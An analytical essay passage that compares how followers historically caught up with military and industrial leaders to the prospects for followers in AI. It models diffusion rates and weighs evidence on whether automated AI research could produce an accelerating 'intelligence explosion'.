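The Dupuy Institute notes that average casualty rates in land battles have fallen since the seventeenth century, apart from a rise in the early and middle nineteenth, even as weapons became more lethal, because armies spread out. A force of 100,000 soldiers occupied 4,000 times as much ground in the late twentieth century as in antiquity. A weaker side can therefore reduce the effect of better weapons by changing how it fights, as the Afghans did against the British with guerrilla warfare in rugged country.

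Leading armies were also slow to use their own inventions. The Historical Evaluation and Research Organization's *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964), the study for the US Army in which Dupuy's group developed its scores, found that armies usually adopted a weapon 15 to 20 years after its invention. Under good conditions, they then took about 20 more years to work out how to use it fully. This delay gave followers an opportunity, because the weapons they had to match in battle were often a generation older than the newest inventions.

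### Widening before narrowing

Suppose a leader's productivity in making weapons grows by 0.6 to 1.1% a year, Hoffman's two medians, while a follower's grows by 0.1%. If they start level, after 300 years the leader is between 4 and 20 times as productive as the follower. Real followers borrowed from Europe and grew faster than 0.1% a year for long stretches, so this illustrates how slow growth adds up and is not an estimate.

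The few surviving prices are consistent with a gap of that size. Relative to the price of food, handguns in China around 1620 cost three to nine times as much as in England or France. In India in 1819, they cost only about one and a half times as much as cheap British guns made for export to Africa. Hoffman warns against drawing firm conclusions from so few figures. Still, the British were completing their conquest of India at the time, so the price of a musket had evidently stopped being a good guide to military power.

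In the nineteenth century, followers often obtained modern weapons, but by then the leader had newer ones. In 1893 the Ndebele, in what is now Zimbabwe, fielded 5,000 men with rifles against 700 Europeans funded by Cecil Rhodes. The Europeans had machine guns, and the Ndebele suffered more than thirty times as many casualties. The Ndebele would have been superbly armed in 1800. Their infantry weapons may have been only a few decades behind, but weapons were improving so quickly by the late nineteenth century that this gap was enough for the Europeans to conquer them.

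The gap did not widen for every country. Hoffman (2026), in *Why Europe?*, describes how sustained economic growth spread from Britain to much of north-western Europe, the United States and Japan in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, while many other countries lagged behind. Countries faced few formal barriers to buying the technology, and British firms sold armaments know-how to Japan, Italy and Russia. But competing became more expensive, and a follower needed an economy as large as America's or a government as determined as Japan's to do it. Most of the great powers' armies in the First World War had about five million men or more, over 25 times the eighteenth-century average.

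### A steadier frontier after 1900

The colonial empires stopped growing after the First World War and had almost gone by the late 1970s. The military frontier kept advancing during this time, but after 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union led it. Western European governments chose to spend on recovery and welfare instead of trying to match them, so the colonies' former rulers were themselves falling behind. The gap between, say, India and Britain therefore narrowed partly because Britain fell behind the leaders, and that part of the narrowing is little evidence of whether India was catching up with the frontier.

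Weapons also advanced less evenly than before. Bombers and missiles kept improving, and the atomic bomb was, according to a study by the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization, the first weapon whose invention alone changed the balance of power. But the rate of fire of small arms has not risen since the early or middle twentieth century, and the assault rifle, which modern armies adopted after the Second World War, is still the standard infantry weapon. Once a technology stops improving, even a slow learner eventually catches up. A guerrilla with an assault rifle in the 1960s had much the same personal weapon as the soldier he was fighting, which was not true of the Ndebele in 1893. In Vietnam, according to the same study, guerrillas armed themselves with weapons taken from their enemies.

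In the wider economy, the leading countries came to grow at a steady pace. American income per person grew by about 2% a year in the second half of the twentieth century, and output per worker grew by 2.14% a year between 1959 and 2006. Davidson describes 150 years of constant growth in the most advanced economies, which suggests that this steady growth was long-lasting.

Growth of 2% is fast by historical standards, about twice the pace of European gunmaking before 1800, so the followers that caught up after 1950 did not owe their success to an unusually slow leader. They grew at 6 or 8%, and it helped them considerably that the leader's growth did not accelerate. At 2% growth, being fifty years behind the leader meant a 2.7-fold gap. If the leader's growth had risen to 4% and stayed there, the same lag would eventually have meant a 7-fold gap. Many countries did not catch up even though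 the leader's growth was steady.

Some technologies also advanced much faster than the average for the whole economy. New spinning machines cut the price of cotton yarn in Britain by 93% between 1785 and 1825, halving it about every ten years, while productivity in the country as a whole barely grew. By 2006 computers had made calculation seven trillion times cheaper than working by hand, which is almost 43 halvings of the cost. AI is a single technology of this kind, so the 2% rate at which rich countries grew is a poor guide to the speed of the frontier that followers in AI have to chase.

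## When copying outpaces the frontier

A follower can grow faster than the leader mainly because it does not have to repeat the leader's research. Whether it catches up depends on how fast it copies and how fast the frontier advances. Economists have modelled this race since the 1960s, and one of their results is important for the colonial comparison. When the frontier speeds up, a follower can end up fewer years behind the leader than before and yet much weaker relative to it.

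### Why copying costs less than discovery

The idea that being behind can be an advantage comes mainly from the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron. His *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962) argues that Karl Marx was only half right to say that the more industrialised country shows the less developed one its own future. Germany followed Britain's path in the nineteenth century, but latecomers often industrialised at a different speed, partly because they could borrow technology that others had already paid to develop.

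Abramovitz (1986), in *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind*, explains the follower's advantage by how outdated its machines are. Suppose a leader and a follower each replace a twenty-year-old machine with the best one available. The leader's old machine was the best in the world when it was new, so the replacement brings twenty years of progress. The follower's was already thirty years out of date when it was new, so the replacement brings fifty. As the follower catches up, these gains get smaller and its growth slows.

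Copying still costs money. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes the first attempt to measure how much, which covered 48 new products from American chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. Rivals had already copied 34 of them, and the original firms estimated the cost and time of copying the rest. On average, a copy cost about 65% as much as the original and took about 70% as long, counting everything from research to building the factory. For one product in seven, copying was no cheaper, often because the original firm had practical know-how that patents do not disclose. Patents were a weak barrier. They raised the cost of copying by a median of 11%, and rivals copied 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

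A 35% saving would let a follower with the leader's budget copy about three products for every two that the leader invents. With half the budget, it could copy only about three for every four and would fall further behind. The product-by-product comparison probably understates the copier's advantage, since a copier also avoids the leader's failed attempts. But these were American firms with access to similar engineers and suppliers, which few colonies had.

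### What followers need before they can copy

Abramovitz uses the term "social capability" for the skills and institutions that let a country use borrowed technology, such as technical education, large companies, and banks able to finance them. A country's potential for rapid growth is greatest when it is "technologically backward but socially advanced", as Japan and much of western Europe were after the Second World War. He admits that nobody knows exactly what social capability is or how to measure it. The explanation can become circular if we conclude that a country had the capability simply because it caught up.

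Abramovitz ranked 16 countries by output per hour worked and compared the ranking with their later growth to see whether poorer countries did grow faster. A rank correlation of −1 would mean that the least productive country grew fastest, the next least productive second fastest, and so on. The correlation was −0.97 between 1870 and 1979, but only −0.32 between 1870 and 1890, and +0.48 between 1938 and 1950, when the more productive countries tended to pull further ahead. The long-run figure also partly reflects the choice of countries. All 16 had industrialised by the time Abramovitz wrote, so the sample excluded countries that started poor and stayed poor.

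Capital is another constraint. Gerschenkron observed that latecomers often relied on institutions that had played little part in Britain's industrialisation, such as big investment banks in Germany and the state in Russia. The further behind a country was, the more forcefully these institutions had to direct money into industry. Japan could do this because it kept its own government, but a colony could not easily do so because its government answered to the colonial power.

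Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026), in *Technology and Economic Development*, combine these obstacles in a model of firms that choose how much to spend on adopting foreign technology. Poor education or management makes each attempt less productive. Corruption and insecure property rights reduce what a firm gains from succeeding, and a shortage of credit makes the attempt harder to finance. The technology may also suit the leader's conditions better than the follower's. Breeders in rich countries, for example, develop seeds to resist local pests. According to research cited in the paper, such mismatches explain up to 20% of the differences in farm productivity between countries.

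### The dispute over complex weapons

Some technologies are also harder to copy than others. Many scholars of international relations have treated weapons as fairly easy to copy. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, for example, has written that copying specific technologies is not difficult. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), he argued that whether a state adopts a military innovation depends mainly on whether it can afford it and whether its armed forces can reorganise to use it. Aircraft carriers have spread to few navies because they require a lot of money and reorganisation.

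Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that the hardware itself has become the obstacle to catching up. In their account, copying beats inventing only if the follower can acquire the necessary industrial base fairly easily and the leader's know-how spreads quickly. Both conditions held around 1900. In 1905 Japan's navy consisted mostly of British-made warships, but by 1913 Japan had commissioned two warships that were faster and heavier than their British counterparts. Imperial Germany quickly matched Britain's *Dreadnought*, the battleship that made earlier ones obsolete.

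Since then, weapons have become much more complicated. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The American F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software, the F-22 of 2006 on 1.7 million and the F-35 of 2015 on 5.6 million. In a modern jet engine, an error of a tenth of a millimetre can stop the parts from working together. Much of what engine builders know about avoiding such errors comes from experience and isn't written down. In War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, Gilli and Gilli quote the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." Gilli and Gilli conclude that China, despite years of hacking and a globalised economy, has struggled to match the F-22. In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), they add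 that China also lagged in jet engines and aerospace software.

The argument is convincing about jet engines, but the comparison between Germany and China has a weakness. Imperial Germany was already a leading industrial power when it copied the *Dreadnought*, whereas China in 2000 was still much poorer than the United States. Some of China's difficulty may therefore come from starting out poorer, and should fade as it grows richer. USCC's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, testimony to a US congressional commission in 2014, supports this reading. It attributes the improvement in Chinese weapons mainly to better manufacturing and to foreign technology, obtained partly by espionage, and describes manufacturing as no longer an obstacle. China's own stealth fighter entered service in 2017, about twelve years after the F-22. Even if the aircraft is inferior,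 the delay is not long by the standards of earlier followers.

Complexity therefore seems to slow copying without stopping it, and it slows some followers much more than others.

### The Nelson–Phelps model

In *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (1966), Nelson and Phelps wanted to explain why education pays. They had noticed that better-educated American farmers adopted new methods sooner, and concluded that education matters most where technology keeps changing. Economists have since applied their equation to whole countries.

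Write L for the leader's capability and F for the follower's. Each year the follower closes a fraction c of the gap between them. This fraction is the diffusion rate, and it is higher for a better-educated follower:

**dF/dt = c × (L − F)**

The left-hand side is the follower's gain per year. Meanwhile the leader grows at rate g. Let x be the follower's level as a share of the leader's, F/L. Copying raises this share and the leader's progress lowers it:

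**dx/dt = c × (1 − x) − g × x**

The share stops changing when the two terms are equal, so that c × (1 − x) = g × x. Solving for x gives the level at which the follower settles, and turning the fraction over gives the ratio gap:

**x = c / (c + g), and so L/F = 1 + g/c**

A follower that starts far below this level grows faster than the leader at first. Its growth then slows until it matches the leader's, and from then on the ratio stays the same. The follower catches up completely if the frontier stops moving, but not otherwise.

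Suppose c is 4% a year, the average rate at which Comin and colleagues found countries converging in their use of a technology, and g is 1.5% a year, roughly the pace at which European infantry firepower improved before 1750. The leader's level then settles at 1 + 1.5/4, or about 1.4, times the follower's, which puts the follower ln(1.375)/0.015, or about 21, years behind.

Given the ratio L/F and the growth rate g, the equation also gives the diffusion rate, c = g/(L/F − 1). Around 1620, Chinese handguns cost three to nine times as much as English or French ones relative to food. If European gunmaking was improving by 1% a year and the gap was stable, that implies a diffusion rate of only 0.1 to 0.5% a year. This estimate is very rough, because it rests on few prices and the gap may still have been widening. But it is so far below 4% that followers must have become much better at learning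 between the seventeenth century and the twentieth. The frontier also sped up, but by less, so on these figures the former colonies and other latecomers that caught up did so mainly because c had risen so much.

In this model, a follower can never overtake the leader. But Japan built the first battleship with 16-inch guns, and the United States had overtaken Britain by the early twentieth century. Both countries did their own research, which the equation leaves out.

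### Followers that fall out of reach

In the Nelson–Phelps equation, the follower's percentage growth rate is c × (L/F − 1), which rises with the gap and has no upper limit. With c at 4%, a follower at a tenth of the leader's level would grow by 36% a year. South Korea, one of the fastest followers on record, grew by about 6% a year.

Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, compare this with a second version, in which a distant technology is harder to adopt because the follower lacks the skills and equipment that go with it. The follower's percentage growth rate becomes

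**(dF/dt)/F = c × (1 − F/L)**

When the two are close together, this model behaves almost the same as the first. When the follower is far behind, F/L is close to zero and the follower's growth approaches c, however wide the gap becomes. If g is less than c, the follower settles at 1 − g/c of the leader's level. With c at 4% and g at 1.5%, the leader settles at 1.6 times the follower's level and the lag is 31 years, not very different from the first model. But if the frontier's growth rose above 4%, the follower would fall behind without limit, and its share of the leader's capability would fall towards zero.

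The full version also counts the follower's own innovation, so the condition for keeping up is that copying and innovation together can outpace the leader. A follower with a strong research base could therefore keep up despite a low diffusion rate.

Benhabib and Spiegel tested which version better fitted the productivity of 84 countries between 1960 and 1995, using average years of schooling to measure the ability to learn. The second version fitted better, and it implied that a country whose adults averaged less than 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 would fall further behind the United States. Twenty-seven countries were below that threshold, and 22 of them fell further behind. By 1995 the threshold had risen to 1.95 years because Americans had become better educated, but only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below it.

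This evidence is suggestive at best. Benhabib and Spiegel tested the threshold against the same growth records they had used to estimate it, so the 22 successes show a good fit rather than a successful forecast. When they controlled for geography, life expectancy and openness to trade, the separate effect of schooling was no longer statistically significant, although the evidence for catching up remained.

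The choice between the two versions matters more for AI than it did for the colonies. Acemoglu and colleagues, like Nelson and Phelps, conclude that every country eventually grows as fast as the frontier, however bad its schools or government. They reach this conclusion by assuming that adoption gets easier without limit as a country falls further behind. That assumption is fairly harmless when the frontier grows by 2% a year, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on it when the frontier doubles every few months.

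### The same equations with a fast frontier

A capability that doubles every six months has a continuous growth rate of ln 2/0.5, or about 139% a year. In the Nelson–Phelps model, if the follower's diffusion rate stays at 4%, the leader's capability settles at 1 + 1.39/0.04, or about 36, times the follower's. The follower's lag is only ln(36)/1.39, or about 2.6 years, because the leader's own capability grows 36-fold in that time.

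If copying speeds up as much as the frontier has, by a factor of about 92, the diffusion rate becomes 370% a year. A continuous rate can exceed 100%, and at this one the follower would close half of a stationary gap in about ten weeks, compared with 17 years at 4%. The ratio returns to 1.4, and the lag shrinks to less than three months.

| Frontier growth | Diffusion rate | Ratio gap, Nelson–Phelps | Time lag, Nelson–Phelps | Ratio gap, Benhabib–Spiegel |
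|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% a year | 4% a year | 1.4 | 21 years | 1.6 |
| 5% a year | 4% a year | 2.3 | 16 years | grows without limit |
| 20% a year | 4% a year | 6 | 9 years | grows without limit |
| Doubles every six months | 4% a year | 36 | 2.6 years | grows without limit |
| Doubles every six months | 370% a year | 1.4 | under 3 months | 1.6 |

The figures in the table are illustrations, not forecasts. The 4% describes how the use of civilian technologies spread, and nobody has shown that it applies to AI. In both models, the ratio gap depends only on the speed of the frontier divided by the speed of copying. A follower in AI would therefore be in the same relative position as a twentieth-century latecomer if copying had accelerated as much as the frontier, and in a far worse one if it had not.

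The first four rows also show why a short lag is weak evidence that a follower is doing well. The follower copies no better from one row to the next, but its lag in the Nelson–Phelps model falls from 21 years to 2.6, even as the leader goes from 1.4 times as capable as the follower to 36 times.

Parts of copying could plausibly become 92 times faster. A follower can read a published method in a day and copy a stolen file in minutes, and AI developers learn from one another much faster than armies learned to make guns. A five-month lag behind a frontier that doubles every six months would imply a diffusion rate of about 180% a year, over forty times the historical 4%. This is an upper estimate because it counts progress from rivals' own research as copying. Other parts of copying still take years, such as building factories and power stations or training engineers. If a technology needs both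 kinds, the slow parts will probably determine how fast followers can copy it.

### How Britain tried to stop the copying

Both models treat the diffusion rate as fixed, but a leader can try to lower it, and Britain tried something like this for more than a century. In the Nelson–Phelps model, cutting the diffusion rate, c, from 4% to 2% while the frontier grows at 1.5% would raise the ratio gap from 1.4 to 1.75 and the lag from 21 years to 37.

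Around 1719 Parliament made it illegal for skilled craftsmen to leave for rival countries. The government was then most worried about losing iron founders and watchmakers. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists the laws that followed. Between 1749 and 1786 Parliament extended the bans to textile tools and machines, then to equipment for the metal trades, paper-making, glass and pottery. In 1799 it added penalties for enticing coal miners abroad.

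Foreign governments had good reason to recruit skilled workers, because manuals were few and unreliable. According to ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer*, a history from a European network of industrial heritage sites, France employed John Holker, a Catholic born near Manchester, for several decades to collect samples of English tools and persuade experienced workmen to emigrate. Samuel Slater, the most famous emigrant, went on his own initiative. He had served an apprenticeship in an English cotton mill, and he sailed to America in 1789. By the following year he had spinning machines running in Rhode Island, built largely from memory, 21 years after Richard Arkwright patented the original machine in 1769.

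Officials could do little about men like Slater. Jeremy tells of Samuel Mearbeck, a Sheffield cutler who reached Boston with his tools. American customs officers asked how he had left England without swearing a false oath. They laughed and wrote down his answer, a line from a satirical poem saying that the blame for an oath lies with whoever imposes it.

In 1824 a parliamentary committee reported that it was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to keep determined artisans in the country, according to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament. Parliament repealed the ban on their emigration that year but kept the ban on exporting many kinds of machinery, which was hardly working any better. The MP Joseph Hume told the Commons in 1825 that customs officers found it very hard to tell a prohibited machine from a permitted one. France charged a 35% duty on English machines that Britain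 allowed out, but readily admitted a machine if the importer swore he had smuggled it. William Huskisson, the minister responsible for trade, agreed that Parliament should not keep laws it could not enforce. He had already allowed exports of hydraulic presses and some other machines on his own authority, and conceded that this was perhaps not strictly legal.

The two policies also worked against each other, because once artisans could leave freely, the ban on exporting machines gave the best machine-makers a reason to go abroad and build them there. A speaker in Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery* complained that this was happening day after day. Parliament repealed the machinery ban in 1843.

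The bans probably did slow some followers, since smuggling costs money and not every mechanic had Slater's memory, but nobody has a good estimate of how much. They certainly failed to keep the technology in Britain, partly because it was so simple. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a short commentary on Jeremy's research, contrasts a spinning jenny with the equipment that makes computer chips, which has thousands of parts, many of them advanced products from third countries. British smugglers could buy insurance against discovery, whereas many foreign companies today make a special effort to obey American export rules because they fear the penalties. A leader whose penalties deter foreign companies, and whose technology is hard to build from memory, has a better chance of keeping c low than Britain had.

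## Whether AI research can keep speeding itself up

Nelson and Phelps, and later Benhabib and Spiegel, treated the leader's growth rate as fixed. That was a reasonable simplification for guns, because a better musket did little to help anyone design the next one. AI systems, however, can write software and run experiments, and those tasks make up much of AI research. If better AI does more of the research that leads to better AI, the frontier could keep speeding up without any more researchers or chips. Followers would then have to copy faster and faster to keep the ratio gap constant.

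### The feedback loop

The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. His argument leaves open whether each step would take less time than the one before.

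*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) presents a recent version of this argument (R&D is research and development). Its authors include employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American AI developers. They concentrate on software because a developer can put an improved AI system to work on its successor almost at once, whereas better chips need factories that take years to build. They calculate that if AI systems matched expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

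*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates two effects of a new algorithm (a method for training or running AI). The algorithm makes AI systems more capable, which adds to the research workforce. It also changes how hard the next algorithm is to find, which can work against the first effect.

### Ideas get harder to find

Growth economists have studied the second effect for decades. *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995) pointed out that the number of American scientists and engineers had risen about fivefold since 1950 without any lasting increase in economic growth. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found the same pattern in individual industries. For example, the number of components on a computer chip kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 sustaining that pace took 18 times as many researchers as in 1971.

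The severity of this problem is measured by the returns to research, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, so r for chips was roughly 5. For the American economy as a whole, estimates by Bloom and colleagues imply an r of about 0.3. Ideas became harder to find in both cases, but each doubling of research effort on chips still produced several doublings of density.

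Chip density did not explode, despite the high r, because people did most of the research and the number of researchers grew slowly. Faster chips helped design the next chips but did not replace the researchers.

### The threshold

Suppose AI does all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of chips. Let S be software efficiency, the amount of AI work those chips can do, and let Q be the total research done so far. By the definition of r, S is proportional to Q^r, so doubling S requires multiplying Q by 2^(1/r). At r = 1.5 this factor is 1.59, which means the next doubling takes 59% as much research as has been done so far.

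Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the previous one. But after each doubling, the same chips also do twice as much research per year. The time a doubling takes changes by the ratio of the two:

**2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)**

When r = 1, the ratio is 1 and growth is exponential. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. When r is below 1, progress slows even though the AI workforce keeps growing. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months and that r stays constant.

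| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 7 years | 27 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2 months | 3.1 years |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 3 weeks | 2.2 years |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 10 days | 1.7 years |

At r = 1.5, the formula allows infinitely many doublings within about two and a half years. That is impossible, because any given task must need some minimum amount of computing. So r must eventually fall below 1, and the practical question is how many doublings happen before it does.

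The threshold applies only once AI does all the research. Before then, progress can accelerate because AI is taking over a growing share of the work. This can happen even if r is below 1, but it stops once AI does all of the work. Faster progress today is therefore weak evidence that progress will keep accelerating after full automation.

### Estimates of r

Nobody has yet seen AI do all of its own research, so estimates of r come from research by people. If the efficiency of some kind of software doubled six times while cumulative research effort doubled four times, r was 1.5.

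Epoch AI, an organisation that collects data on AI progress, published several early estimates of r. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) put r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, whose developers log their experiments publicly. Epoch's central estimate for computer vision was about 1.4, but it relied on much poorer data on research effort.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded from evidence of this kind that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) then simulated what would follow full automation, using values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, centred on 1.2. About 58% of that range lies above the threshold on a logarithmic scale. They estimated the chance of fitting more than three years of AI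 progress into one at about 60%, and more than ten years at about 20%.

Newer estimates of r are slightly higher. According to Chan and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would advance at ten times today's pace within about a year and a half of full automation.

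These estimates are uncertain because nobody has a good count of how much effort went into AI research. Any growth in effort that the data miss makes r look too high. In the example above, if effort had doubled six times instead of four, r would be 1.0 instead of 1.5. The stock of computers available for experiments also grew enormously over the same years, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from extra computing. Chan and colleagues note that a better estimate would require data on how AI companies divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, but the companies rarely publish this.

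On present evidence, r is somewhat more likely to be above 1 than below it, but a value of 1.2 would have much milder consequences than 1.9.

### Whether research would run out of compute

Another assumption behind the threshold is that research needs only researchers. In practice, researchers test an idea by training a model with it, which takes compute (computing hardware and processing time). If a company had a million AI systems working as researchers but only today's chips, most of these researchers might have to wait to run an experiment. They would also be running on many of the same chips.

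The formula can include this effect. Suppose that doubling AI labour, with no more compute for experiments, multiplies research output by 2^a, where a is between 0 and 1. Each software doubling then takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the one before, and progress accelerates only if r × a is greater than 1. If r is 1.5, a must be above 0.67. If a is only 0.5, each doubling takes 12% longer than the last, and if extra labour adds nothing, each takes 59% longer.

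The value of a might also change as AI labour became more plentiful. Economists describe how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, plentiful labour can make up for scarce compute, but if σ is below 1, scarce compute limits how much research can speed up. In a standard production function where labour and compute start out equally important, even unlimited labour would speed up research by at most 16 times if σ is 0.8, and by at most 2 times if σ is 0.5. If σ is 0, extra labour achieves nothing.

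Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate σ for AI research, using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. If compute easily replaces researchers, companies should shift heavily towards compute when it becomes cheaper relative to wages. In the baseline model they did, and σ was well above 1. In a second model, σ is close to zero. This model accounts for the growing size of frontier AI models, which means the same amount of compute allows fewer full-scale experiments.

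So data from the same companies over the same decade support opposite conclusions, depending on whether experiments have to grow with the largest models to stay useful. Chan and colleagues think the data can't yet settle this. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models. But researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and more research might improve those predictions. Better researchers could also waste fewer experiments. In some tests, AI systems have been better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would work.

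Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, raises another possibility, that many new algorithms only help at larger scales. If so, past software progress depended on growing compute, and would slow if compute stopped growing, however many AI researchers there were.

Training time could be a bottleneck as well as compute. Training a leading model can take three months or more, though developers can also keep improving a model after its main training run. Some research tasks may also stay out of AI's reach for longer than others. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a collection of tasks in which doing more of one cannot fully make up for neglecting another. In this model, better software lets the same chips do more AI research and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The distinction matters because if a system can't choose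 good research questions, people still have to choose them, even with a million more copies of the system running.

In my judgement the compute objection is more serious than diminishing returns, because an r of 1.5 is no help if a is low.

### How fast AI is improving

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of the pace of AI progress, the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate.

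METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how these horizons are measured. METR pays professionals to attempt self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. AI systems then attempt the same tasks. For each system, METR fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The system's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

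A 27-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a system works alone for 27 hours, since AI is usually several times faster than people on tasks it completes. It also doesn't mean that a system can replace an employee for three days, because the people METR timed were new to the task, as a freelance contractor would be. The tasks were also less messy than real jobs, and a computer could score the results automatically.

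In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon among public models had reached 27 hours, up from about one hour in March 2025. The earlier rates in the table come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
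|---|---|---|
| January 2026, models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| November 2026 | about 110 days | 10-fold |

The pace at which AI time horizons are growing is fairly well established. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a plausible systematic error could make them 2.3 times too long or too short.

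In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) compared the time horizons that benchmark scores imply at an 80% success rate with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The implied horizons were 33 times as long as the horizons on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Naam is partly criticizing other people's extrapolations rather than METR's own measurements, but a gap this large is a good reason not to treat a time horizon as a measure of research ability.

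### Whether progress is accelerating

A doubling time of 3.6 months is extremely fast, but progress is accelerating only if the doubling time is shrinking. It appears to have shrunk since 2019, but there is little evidence of a recent change. The November figure is just inside the uncertainty range of January's estimate, which was 131 days with a lower bound of 107, and METR had also changed its tasks.

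The same proportional increase in the time a task takes people can also be harder for AI at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models moved through this easier range in roughly 2023 and 2024. If each doubling of the time horizon has since become harder but still comes at least as quickly, the underlying ability may have accelerated more than the horizons suggest.

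Other measures show a clearer break. OpenAI published figures on how well 13 of its models predict text from its own codebase after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the prediction error fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year from February 2026, about seven times as fast.

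The break probably has an ordinary explanation, at least in part. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that the model released around March 2026 combined two years of human research with a delayed increase in compute. That would produce a sudden drop in error without AI having done much of the research. The measure also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by trial and reward to solve problems and write code, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

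Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports that AI progress accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted these subjects, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up as much in other subjects.

### How much of the speed-up AI caused

The most direct evidence comes from inside Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

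Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on an index that combines many benchmarks (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but considers this very uncertain.

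*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers were more confident in rejecting one alternative explanation for the acceleration, faster growth in training compute, which they ruled out. They also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

A rival explanation for the speedup doesn't depend on AI doing research. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2026), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, observes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's rate of improvement also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Anthropic may have gotten the same benefit from reasoning models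 a year later. Nobody credited AI agents with the 2024 jump, because they weren't good enough to have caused it.

This fits the public data well, including the smaller speed-up across all developers. It is harder to reconcile with how Anthropic now works. The company told researchers that the share of its R&D work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. It would be surprising if AI had contributed nothing to the speed-up since then. But the 80% figure rests on evidence that outsiders can't check.

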